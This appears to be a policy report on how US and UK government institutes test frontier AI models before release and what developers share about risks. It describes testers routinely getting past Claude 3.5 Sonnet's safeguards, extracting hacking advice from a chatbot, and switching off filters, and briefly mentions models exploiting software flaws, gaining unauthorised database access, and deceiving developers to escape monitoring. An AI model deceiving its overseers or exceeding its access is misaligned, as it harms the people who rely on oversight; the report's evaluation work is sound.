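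NIST wrote in the new announcement that the agreements "support information-sharing", a phrase that does not appear in its August 2024 release. In that respect the new announcement is closer to the White House pledge. NIST did not explain who would share what. The sentence quoted also mentions voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of international competition in AI, so the phrase could mean that developers tell officials about dangers they have found, or only that officials and developers discuss test results.

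NIST also said the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not break the number down by company or by whether the test came before or after release. It is therefore unclear from this total how often any one developer gave early access, or whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI had already let the institute test a model before they signed.

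Microsoft reached agreements with both institutes at the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with the US institute on probing models for unexpected behaviour, possible misuse and failures. Its work with the UK institute would cover how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards around them, and how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations. Microsoft wrote that the agreements included joint testing of its frontier models, but only NIST specified testing before release. Microsoft may have promised the UK institute the same, though its description would also fit a research partnership that uses models already on sale.

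xAI has an announced agreement only with the US institute. For the British side there is still little beyond Sunak's remark of 2023, which predates the institute's first tests and does not identify a model.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a separate, voluntary framework under which developers could offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The White House completed the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is therefore unclear how the framework relates to the May agreements, and whether a company that signed one of them must do anything more to take part.

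### Meta and Amazon

In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models with the federal government, according to a New York Times report cited on 23 June in Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). The administration had emailed Meta to press it to submit its models for voluntary review, the newspaper reported. Meta had launched a new model, Muse Spark, in April. The company told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, but it is unclear whether it has.

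Meta objected to foreign oversight in 2024, but that does not explain why it went another two years without an agreement with the US government. The lack of testing also mattered more for Meta than it would have for most rivals, because Meta published the weights of its main Llama models in 2024.

Amazon made both pledges, but it is not known whether either institute has ever used one of its models before release. If Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement in June 2026, as the New York Times reported, then either Amazon had an unannounced agreement or the Times did not count it as a major AI developer. The second explanation is more likely, because Reuters listed the five companies that were working with the government or had agreed to, and Amazon was not among them.

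## How an early test works and what two of them found

The two institutes' joint reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are detailed enough to trace each test from the first trial runs to the findings officials sent to the developer. They also contain scores that are easy to misread.

### From first access to findings

Testers do much of their work before they get the model, because the company may be close to releasing it by the time access begins, as the UK AI Security Institute explained in October 2024. Before connecting to the model, they write down the tasks, the scoring rules and the kind of claims they expect to make, and they review a draft of the results report. They leave only the final prompts and settings open, because those depend on how the model behaves. The institute also uses a code name for each main company and each early test, so that people outside the testing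 team do not learn about an unreleased product.

The institute was piloting three levels of testing. The first consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and a written report. If these reveal a surprising jump in ability, staff spend a week or two on tests that need people, such as specialists questioning the model. The most thorough level takes several weeks and can include human uplift studies. The institute said it was still working towards this arrangement, so it is unclear how closely the 2024 tests followed it.

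Once they had access, US AISI and UK AISI (as the two institutes were then abbreviated) ran separate tests but followed the same steps, which they set out in their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff first ran trial versions on a development set, a group of practice tasks that do not count towards the score. They checked the results by hand for failures that had little to do with the model's ability, such as an ambiguous instruction or a tool that stopped too early. They corrected the prompts and the test environment, and then ran the full evaluation. The practice tasks have to be separate from the scored ones because testers could otherwise tune their software to the scored questions, which would make the score too high.

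The test of o1 needed an extra round because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) still found faults after the full evaluation. Staff went back to the development set, made the faults less frequent and ran everything again. In both tests, the institutes sent their initial findings to the company before it released the model.

Many of the tasks treat the model as an agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sends the model a text containing the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replies with its next action. The software turns the reply into a command, runs it on an isolated virtual computer, adds the outcome to the record and sends the whole text back. The cycle repeats until the model solves the task or reaches its limit, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests. The tools include a command line, the programming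 language Python and, for hacking tasks, a program that takes compiled software apart.

A score therefore measures the model together with the software around it. A model that could solve a task will still fail if it writes its command in the wrong format, so staff spend part of a short access period on prompts and error handling.

### What the testers could reach

Staff used both models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. They could set each model's tools and instructions and the randomness of its answers. The institutes did not report any access to the models' weights.

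After the companies promised priority access in June 2023, the British government asked them for the weights of their models, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, and officials dropped the request when they saw that they could run most of their planned tests by exchanging text with a model.

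That left the models on the companies' own servers, where staff might watch the tests. Some researchers feared that a developer could then adjust a model to pass. TIME reported a compromise in which the companies kept no logs of the British tests and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed not to enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, the testers asked it about a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, argued that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. His argument is convincing for general laboratory skill, but less so for facts specific to one weapon, which were part of the government's case for testing models itself.

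The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its built-in safeguards. They described it as a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated one might give different results. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release, and it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output.

The institutes described their testing time only as "a limited period of access" and did not give the number of days for either model. The o1 testers ran the full set of evaluations twice, so they must have had more than brief access, but that could mean one week or four. The institutes also did not mention seeing the companies' internal test results or records of past misuse.

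In October 2024, the UK institute said that good testing required a version of the model trained without refusals alongside the one customers would get, the ability to switch safeguards off, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer, including the developer's own test results. Neither joint report records which of these the testers received. An early o1 with some safeguards missing may still refuse the requests that matter most to a tester, unlike a version trained without refusals.

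*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it. It divides model access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, or the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access opens the internals fully. On this scale, the access the institutes described in 2024 was black-box, and it would still have been black-box if they had tested a version trained without refusals.

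The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* likewise found that access normally meant prompting a model through an API, without seeing its training data. In May 2026, British testers still received no information about how leading models were trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

The time available for testing has not clearly improved either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Preparing tests in advance helps, but only for dangers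 the testers have already thought of.

### The results side by side

The institutes compared each new model with several already on the market. The table shows the best result among those comparison models in brackets. Pass@10 is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking challenges (Cybench), Pass@10 | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
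| UK: hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level, Pass@10 | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level, Pass@10 | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning programs (MLAgentBench), average score | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering, success rate | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning, success rate | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
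| US: five sets of practical biology questions (LAB-Bench) | Slightly above human experts on one set, level on one, below on three | Level with human experts on one set, below on four |
| Safeguards | Testers got round them in most cases | Not tested |

Side-by-side scores are not always comparable, because the institutes changed some tests between the two exercises. In MLAgentBench, they raised the message limit from 60 to 100 and the number of attempts from five to ten. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in the first exercise and 49% as a comparison model in the second.

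### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The biology results come only from the US institute, because the UK institute withheld its own. The US institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set about the practical work of biological research. They cover DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. LAB-Bench's creators had also given the questions to experts with doctorates, so the institute had a human score for comparison.

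Tools made a large difference on sequence questions, where Sonnet did slightly better than the experts once the institute gave it a Python environment with software for biologists. The tools had no clear effect on cloning. An early test without tools would have missed the model's best result, and real users have such tools. The institute noted that it had tested help with ordinary research, not knowledge of biological weapons. The published scores are therefore some evidence of how useful Sonnet would be to a laboratory, but only slight evidence of how useful it would be to an attacker.

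To test hacking, the UK institute used 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Fifteen came from a public competition. Specialists wrote the other 32 privately, partly so that no model could have seen the answers during training. Reviewers rated each task by the skill a person would need, such as "apprentice", which means one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

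The upgraded Sonnet solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks (36%) and its predecessor solved four (29%). A difference of one task is weak evidence of progress.

British staff learned more by working alongside the model on tasks it had failed. They gave it hints, or corrected it when it got stuck, to see how much help it needed. In one network task, Sonnet found all the devices and drew up a correct plan but could not carry it out, even with an operator's help. Its weakness was in execution, so a later model that carried out plans more reliably could be much more dangerous even if it planned no better.

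The third domain was software and AI development. The institutes tested this because a model that speeds up AI research could make other risks arrive sooner, for example by helping someone build a specialised hacking system. In MLAgentBench, the agent receives a machine-learning program, such as one that identifies sea animals in photographs, and tries to improve it. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% matches the best human result. Sonnet's average of 57% was the highest, but the institutes found no statistically significant improvement over the previous Sonnet. They gave the older model's average as 48% in the summary and 46% in the detailed results.

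TIME later wrote that the joint tests had found this Claude better than any other model tested at software engineering tasks that might accelerate AI research. Its averages were the highest, but its lead on the British software tasks was slight, at 66% to 64%. The UK institute also acknowledged that it had not run some tasks the planned number of times and may have counted a few technical breakdowns as failures by the model.

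The clearest result was that people could get past the model's safeguards. In US AISI and UK AISI's public summary of the test, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US institute reported circumventing the built-in safeguards in most cases. The UK institute found that people could do so routinely, and in the technical report it judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Some weaknesses of the June version remained in the upgrade.

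Researchers had found weaknesses like Sonnet's in other companies' models. The institutes also did not test measures a developer can take outside the model, such as watching for suspicious accounts. Even so, this part of the exercise gave Anthropic a specific fault to work on, and the finding did not depend on a difference of one or two tasks.

### OpenAI's o1

The o1 report covers three domains and does not include a safeguard test. The institutes did not explain why, but testing incomplete safeguards would have shown little about the product OpenAI was about to sell.

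The two institutes' results on hacking differed. o1 beat every comparison model in the American challenges, but it trailed or matched the upgraded Sonnet in the British ones. The UK institute judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best existing models on its tasks for finding and exploiting weaknesses. It had few harder tasks that might have separated them, since only two of the 47 required an expert.

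o1's apprentice-level score is uncertain because the report gives two figures for it. The summary of the hacking results gives 46%, the same as the upgraded Sonnet, while the detailed results give 36%. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the detailed discussion also describes o1 as weaker than Sonnet at this level. But the institute counted 13 apprentice tasks in this exercise, and 36% of 13 is not a whole number. A difference of one task would not have changed anyone's view of o1, but the discrepancy shows that the report contained an error in a figure officials might well have quoted.

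The Americans also had cyber specialists read the records of what the models had done in each task. The specialists came from the US institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic intelligence. They assessed how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and what each model's strengths might mean for real operations. The government probably learned more from these assessments than from the percentage score, but the institutes did not publish the assessments.

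In the software tests, o1's average combined very different results. On questions for an AI assistant that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, it beat all the comparison models at all three difficulty levels. On another set, where some of the tools were deliberately faulty, it succeeded in 24% of attempts, against 73% for o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released in September. The early version's trouble with calling tools is a more likely cause than such a large decline in reasoning within three months, though the institutes did not say so.

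The number of attempts also affected how strong o1 looked. In MLAgentBench it was level with the best comparison models on a typical attempt, but when the US institute counted only the best of ten attempts, o1 came first with 81%. In biology, the institute put each of the 33 cloning questions to the model 20 times, as a patient user could, and took its most frequent answer. Scored that way, o1 matched the human experts, though it had fallen short of them on single answers.

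### Eighteen tasks against fourteen

Researchers at Stanford University built Cybench, the American hacking test, from 40 challenges in four professional-level competitions. The US institute gave each model ten attempts at every challenge. o1's Pass@10 of 45% means that it solved 18 of the 40 at least once. The best comparison models, the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, each solved 14, or 35%, so the gap of 10 percentage points is a difference of four challenges.

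The institutes published a standard error with each score. It estimates how far the score would typically move if they had drawn a different 40 challenges of the same kind. For a share p of N tasks, the formula they used comes to

√(p(1 − p) / (N − 1)).

The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or 8.0 points, for o1 and 7.6 points for the comparison models. If two models had each taken a separate set of 40 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points. That is larger than the gap itself, so an official who stopped there would conclude that the test had found no difference.

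But the models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task gives a more precise result. According to US AISI and UK AISI, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved and three that none of them did. It solved every task the upgraded Sonnet did and four more. Using these task-by-task differences lowers the standard error of the gap to about 5 points. The evidence is still thin, because if the two models were equally good and chance alone decided which of them solved each of those four tasks, o1 would come out ahead on all four one time in sixteen.

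An official could fairly conclude that o1 was at least as good as the best models on sale at puzzles of this kind, and probably somewhat better. The improvement seemed to be in cryptography, since all three challenges that only o1 solved were in that category. It solved one of them in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. It solved none of the 16 challenges that had taken even the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

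The British results are one reason the official could not conclude that o1 was 10 points better at hacking. Another is that the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges in the first exercise and 14 in the second, so part of any small gap is noise. The standard error also leaves out the effect of the testers' agent software, and a better agent might have raised every score.

The 45% figure also doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve with o1. An attacker might do better by paying for more attempts, since the institutes spent much less on each task than a human specialist would have cost. A real attack could also be harder, because it involves much that a competition puzzle leaves out, such as deceiving employees or avoiding a company's security staff. A sensible briefing in December 2024 would have said that the tests found no sudden jump in hacking ability but were too short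 and narrow to rule one out.

### What the institutes did not judge

Both reports carry a disclaimer against treating the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The institutes called their findings preliminary and partial. The tests measured certain abilities, but a model's risk also depends on who uses it, what protections are in place and how well possible targets defend themselves.

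The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, which may have lowered its scores. Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they wrote that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests. Because of the missing safeguards, the tests could not show how hard the finished product would be to misuse. The UK institute said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time it had.

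A test that finds nothing alarming is weak evidence of safety. Two people who knew about the UK institute's early test of Google's Gemini Ultra told TIME that it found no significant risks that were not already known. Irving told the magazine that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could be done only inside the companies, at least with the access his institute then had.

The institutes planned longer tests after release, as far as their agreements with the companies allowed. These tests can correct an early result, but only once the model is in use.

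### The test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

The 2024 scores are for models that are now far behind the newest ones. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute tested the model and was the only government body outside the United States with access, according to The Star.

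Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. The institute had rebuilt its tasks since 2024 and allowed the models far more computation, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 36% for apprentice tasks. Cybench allows a more direct comparison, and Mythos Preview has nearly reached the maximum score on it, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI. Cybench, where four tasks separated o1 from its rivals, can no longer distinguish between the leading models.

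The UK institute now also uses longer exercises, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. This exercise is much more relevant to officials than a set of separate puzzles, because a real attacker has to link many steps together.

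The simulated network, however, had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected company systems once someone gave it access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, of an industrial system, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

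The institute's reporting had also changed. In 2024 the two institutes published a long technical report on Sonnet, with results for each task, four weeks after its release. In 2026 the UK institute published a short article on Mythos Preview six days after the announcement. It covered only hacking and advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs, which a company's head of security could act on the same day. The article gave researchers less detail for checking the work than the 2024 report had, and again did not state how long the testers had had the model.

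Testers may now get more control over safeguards than the 2024 reports describe. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes a 2026 exercise in which the UK institute switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests to measure the most a model could do. This gives a better estimate of the danger if the filters fail or someone steals the model, but it is less useful for judging what an ordinary customer could do. The safeguards can still be broken. The Star reported in May 2026 that British testers had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares such findings with the companies so that they can fix the weaknesses.

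The Mythos test also showed that results can depend on which version a company hands over. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and the industrial simulation in three of ten. Epoch AI identifies this as the version that Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. When the institute published its first results six days later, those partners were already using a stronger model than the one it described.

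## What a test cannot tell a government and the company could

Anthropic's partners were using a stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one the UK institute described. Only Anthropic could have told the institute this, and it may well have done so, but the institute could not have learned it from test scores. Developers know many things like this, which is the main reason to doubt that giving a government early access to a model amounts to sharing information about its risks.

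### The argument that access is sharing

A government that tests a model learns about dangerous capabilities directly, without having to trust the company's account. In the o1 test, specialists from CISA and the NSA could judge for themselves which of the model's strengths mattered for real operations. Even an honest summary from OpenAI would have given them less evidence for that judgment.

Testers may also find a danger that the developer missed and so could not have reported. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, by the think tank CEPA, the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. CEPA wrote that these would have let users develop biological weapons and that none remained at release. The claim about weapons is probably too strong, because someone who gets past a safeguard still needs materials and laboratory skill. But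 British officials did learn of serious faults in an unreleased model by testing it.

The White House pledge does not specify how companies should share risk information, so a company could argue that giving a government access to its model counts as sharing. If the pledge was meant to help governments understand the dangers of new models, a company that lets expert testers examine its model has done more toward that than one that sends a reassuring memo.

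### What stays with the company

In the GPT-5 case, however, the government told the company about the faults. The pledge's title covers sharing in both directions, but officials could inform developers without a promise from them. Officials lacked the information that developers already held.

Some of that information comes from the company's own tests. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) lists evaluations of harmful content, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), invented facts and bias. It also describes research on monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. The institutes tested three domains, which included none of these subjects. Officials could read about them when OpenAI published the card on the day it released o1. It is not known whether they heard anything sooner.

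A test also does not show a government what data the model was trained on. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in May 2024 that testers without this information can hardly assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities that nobody foresaw. It can also be hard to tell how much of a score reflects memory. All 40 Cybench challenges came from public competitions, so o1 may have seen solutions to some of them in training, which would account for part of its 45% score. OpenAI could have searched its training data for those solutions, which the testers could not do. The UK institute's private tasks did not have this problem.

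The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a government tests one version of a model and the public gets another. This can happen without bad faith, because developers keep adjusting a model until release and small changes can affect its behaviour unpredictably. The o1 testers relied on OpenAI to tell them what would change before release.

A test covers one model for a short time. The developer can see how people misuse the models it already sells, and it knows what it is training next. Early access is therefore a reasonable substitute for a company's report on the capabilities that testers think to examine, but a poor substitute for its information about misuse, incidents and future models.

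### The o1 test and the three kinds of risk information

The White House pledge names three kinds of risk information, and the o1 test contributed substantially to only one of them.

| Risk information | What the o1 test gave officials | What OpenAI could have added | Other possible channels in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety risks | Little | Its tests for harmful content, bias and invented facts, and its experience with earlier models | System card, briefings |
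| Dangerous or emergent capabilities | Scores and detailed records in biology, hacking and software | Its own red-teaming results, findings in other domains, details of training | Compulsory reports under the 2023 executive order, briefings |
| Attempts to circumvent safeguards | Nothing | Records of what users had tried on o1-preview and older models | Public threat reports, briefings |

The pledge does not define "trust and safety". Technology companies usually use the phrase for everyday abuse, such as fraud, harassment and the sexual exploitation of children. If it also covered hacking and biological weapons, the o1 test would have provided some of the promised information. But the pledge lists dangerous capabilities separately, which suggests the narrower meaning.

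Even when testing capabilities, the institutes were less likely to find emergent ones. Nobody plans these, so testers may have no task that would reveal them. OpenAI's staff had more time with o1 and could notice odd behaviour while using it for ordinary work. It is unclear whether the company passed any such observations to the institutes.

The gap was widest for attempts to get around safeguards. Even the successful attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards showed only that people could break them, not how many users were trying, which methods they preferred or what they wanted. When OpenAI released o1, it had been selling o1-preview for twelve weeks, so it had a recent record of such attempts on a closely related model.

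### The voluntary channels

Developers were unlikely to share secrets through NIST's consortium, and it is not known to have passed any confidential information to the government. It had about 280 members by October 2024, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). A developer with an unrepaired flaw in its safeguards would have had good reason not to describe the flaw to so many organisations, some of them competitors.

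The Frontier Model Forum's agreement came closer to the pledge, but its members signed it only in March 2025, after the o1 test. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged information on security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This is good evidence that companies now share information with each other, including on attempts to circumvent safeguards, in line with the pledge.

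Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, describes a pilot of information sharing among the forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot is not evidence that they share the information with governments. Almost three years after the White House pledge, the paper still described sharing with "government partners" as something to explore. Members may use what they learn from each other only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing evaluations or strengthening safeguards. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter noted in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot check whether a member may pass another member's warning to an official.

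The Forum explains this caution by saying that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. It also doesn't want participation in a sharing scheme to trigger a legal duty to report. This approach is sensible for near misses and half-understood warning signs, which a company might otherwise keep to itself. But like the pledge, it lets the company decide what officials hear.

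Companies' threat reports contain information about misuse. In February 2024, for example, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts belonging to hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, whom it had identified with Microsoft's help. Officials can learn from such reports, but they are public, so a company has to leave out details that would help the next attacker. The company also decides when to publish, which is often long after the misuse began.

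Private briefings could fill almost all these gaps. A developer can tell officials about an alarming result the day it appears and include details it would never publish. Because the briefings are private, there is hardly any public record of what companies have said in them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have told the US institute a great deal in 2024, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

### The compulsory reports of 2024

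The best-documented channel for companies' own test results was compulsory. Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, sent a mandatory survey to companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful models.

The bureau described the duty in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Companies had to report what they were training or planned to train, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report red-teaming results and any steps they had taken in response. The bureau wanted results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The institutes did not test o1 in the last two areas.

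The US Department of Commerce announced that, by October 2024, companies had reported red-teaming results, training plans and large computing clusters. The government thus received some of the information companies were meant to share under the White House pledge, in the same year as the first joint tests. But because the companies were obeying an order, their reports are weak evidence of whether they would have kept the pledge without one.

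The order had a high threshold. The rule that the bureau proposed in September would apply the duty to companies that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. The bureau acknowledged that this exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies passed the thresholds for models or computing clusters. A dangerous model trained with less computing could have fallen outside the rule. The survey may have covered more companies, since it also went to those only planning a large model.

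The proposed rule also set reporting deadlines by calendar quarter, so safety results could arrive after a model's public release, although Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) describes the order as requiring companies to share them beforehand. If the rule had been in force when OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and o1 had been above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to notify the bureau of its fourth-quarter activities by 15 January. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which OpenAI would have had 30 days to answer. Results from November's tests might have arrived in mid-February, ten weeks after the release. Officials would have known earlier that the model was coming, because companies would also have had to declare training planned for the next six months.

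The bureau treated the answers as confidential. The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, so passing the answers to the UK institute would have been difficult. It is also unclear whether the US institute saw them, although it was in the same department as the bureau. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) noted that little was publicly known about how these exchanges had worked.

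President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, halting the proposed rule and the requirement to submit test results, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The US institute kept its access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the government could no longer use the order to demand the companies' own findings.

### Laws that now require reports

California was the first American state to restore part of this duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can meet them.

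| Rules | What the developer sends | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Incidents that put life or limb in immediate danger | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
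| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same office | Normally every three months |
| EU code | A report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards | The European Commission's AI Office | By release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report |
| EU code | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

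The American laws mostly concern events. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* quotes a definition of critical safety incidents that includes a catastrophic risk that has come about and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A worrying score in the company's own hacking test is not an incident under this definition.

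If a company's tests show that its new model gives real help with cyberattacks, that result does not require it to warn officials before release under either state law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases the model. State officials can read the summary then, along with everyone else. Under the EU code, the AI Office would receive a fuller account at about the same time. The code comes closest to what the White House pledge seemed to offer on capabilities, but the information goes to an EU office in Brussels.

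The summaries on internal use are the most useful new information, because they can cover models that no outsider has tested and the company may never sell. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from SB 53's public disclosure requirements, and the state receives them in confidence. But the summaries only have to cover the catastrophic risk of using the model inside the company, which leaves out most of what customers might do with it.

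Reports to California do not automatically reach the US institute. State officials may forward incident reports to the federal government, but they must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The provision does not list foreign governments as recipients, so the UK institute cannot receive the reports through it.

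The incident reports may also contain little detail. A company has to give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons it qualifies as an incident and whether internal use was involved. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, supports SB 53's requirement that companies disclose evidence the government can check. But it also calls for California to ensure that the state learns enough about serious incidents, and notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Many events like these would fall outside SB 53's definition of an incident if nobody died and the model did not deceive its developer.

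### Whether any of these rules ended the pledge

If any regulation replaced the White House pledge, it was probably the 2023 executive order. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that the order "codifies" the July commitments. If that were strictly true, a company could argue that its pledge lapsed when the survey went out in January 2024, months before the first joint test, and that nothing in the text revived it after the order's repeal.

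The argument fails because the order covered too little. It required developers of very large models to report red-teaming results, but it imposed no general duty to report users' attempts to circumvent safeguards or everyday trust and safety problems, and it did not require companies to share anything with one another. The White House also plainly still considered the commitments active, since Apple signed them in July 2024, as Wang and colleagues record.

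SB 53 and the RAISE Act overlap more with the sixth White House commitment, under which companies publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, than with the sharing pledge. On information sharing, they require companies to report serious incidents and internal use to state agencies. The EU code is closer to the pledge in subject matter, but it leaves out most ordinary attempts to defeat safeguards. None of the three is a convincing replacement for the pledge.

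The US government is again asking companies for early access to their models. Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the early-access framework covers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The framework is voluntary, so it does not end the pledge to share risk information.

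## What the public was told and what stayed undisclosed

Outsiders know little about how the 2026 framework works, because the White House has not published it. The 2024 agreements were less secret. NIST announced them, company leaders spoke about them, and the two institutes published detailed reports on two tests. But NIST did not release the agreements themselves, so the public had only short descriptions, which differ on what the companies promised.

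### Different descriptions of the same agreements

In August 2024 NIST wrote that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the US institute to receive access to major new models. This is weaker than a promise to hand over the models. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* was firmer, reporting that the institute "will get to preview" them. Jackson described the memoranda as not legally binding, but NIST's release did not say this.

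Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a broader agreement. In a post that Nextgov/FCW quoted, he welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models", without limiting it to major ones. Releasing a minor model without a government test would fit NIST's description but not Altman's. He said this testing should happen "at a national level" and that the US needed to keep leading, but did not mention the White House pledge. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced it had formalised agreements with both institutes, so by then the arrangement was no longer purely American.

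Jack Clark of Anthropic emphasised the benefit to his company, which was help in finding and reducing risks. The UK institute's leaders wrote only that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had worked with it to test their most advanced models, which does not commit anyone to further tests. None of these descriptions includes a commitment by the companies to tell officials what they already know about their models.

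### What NIST meant by building on the commitments

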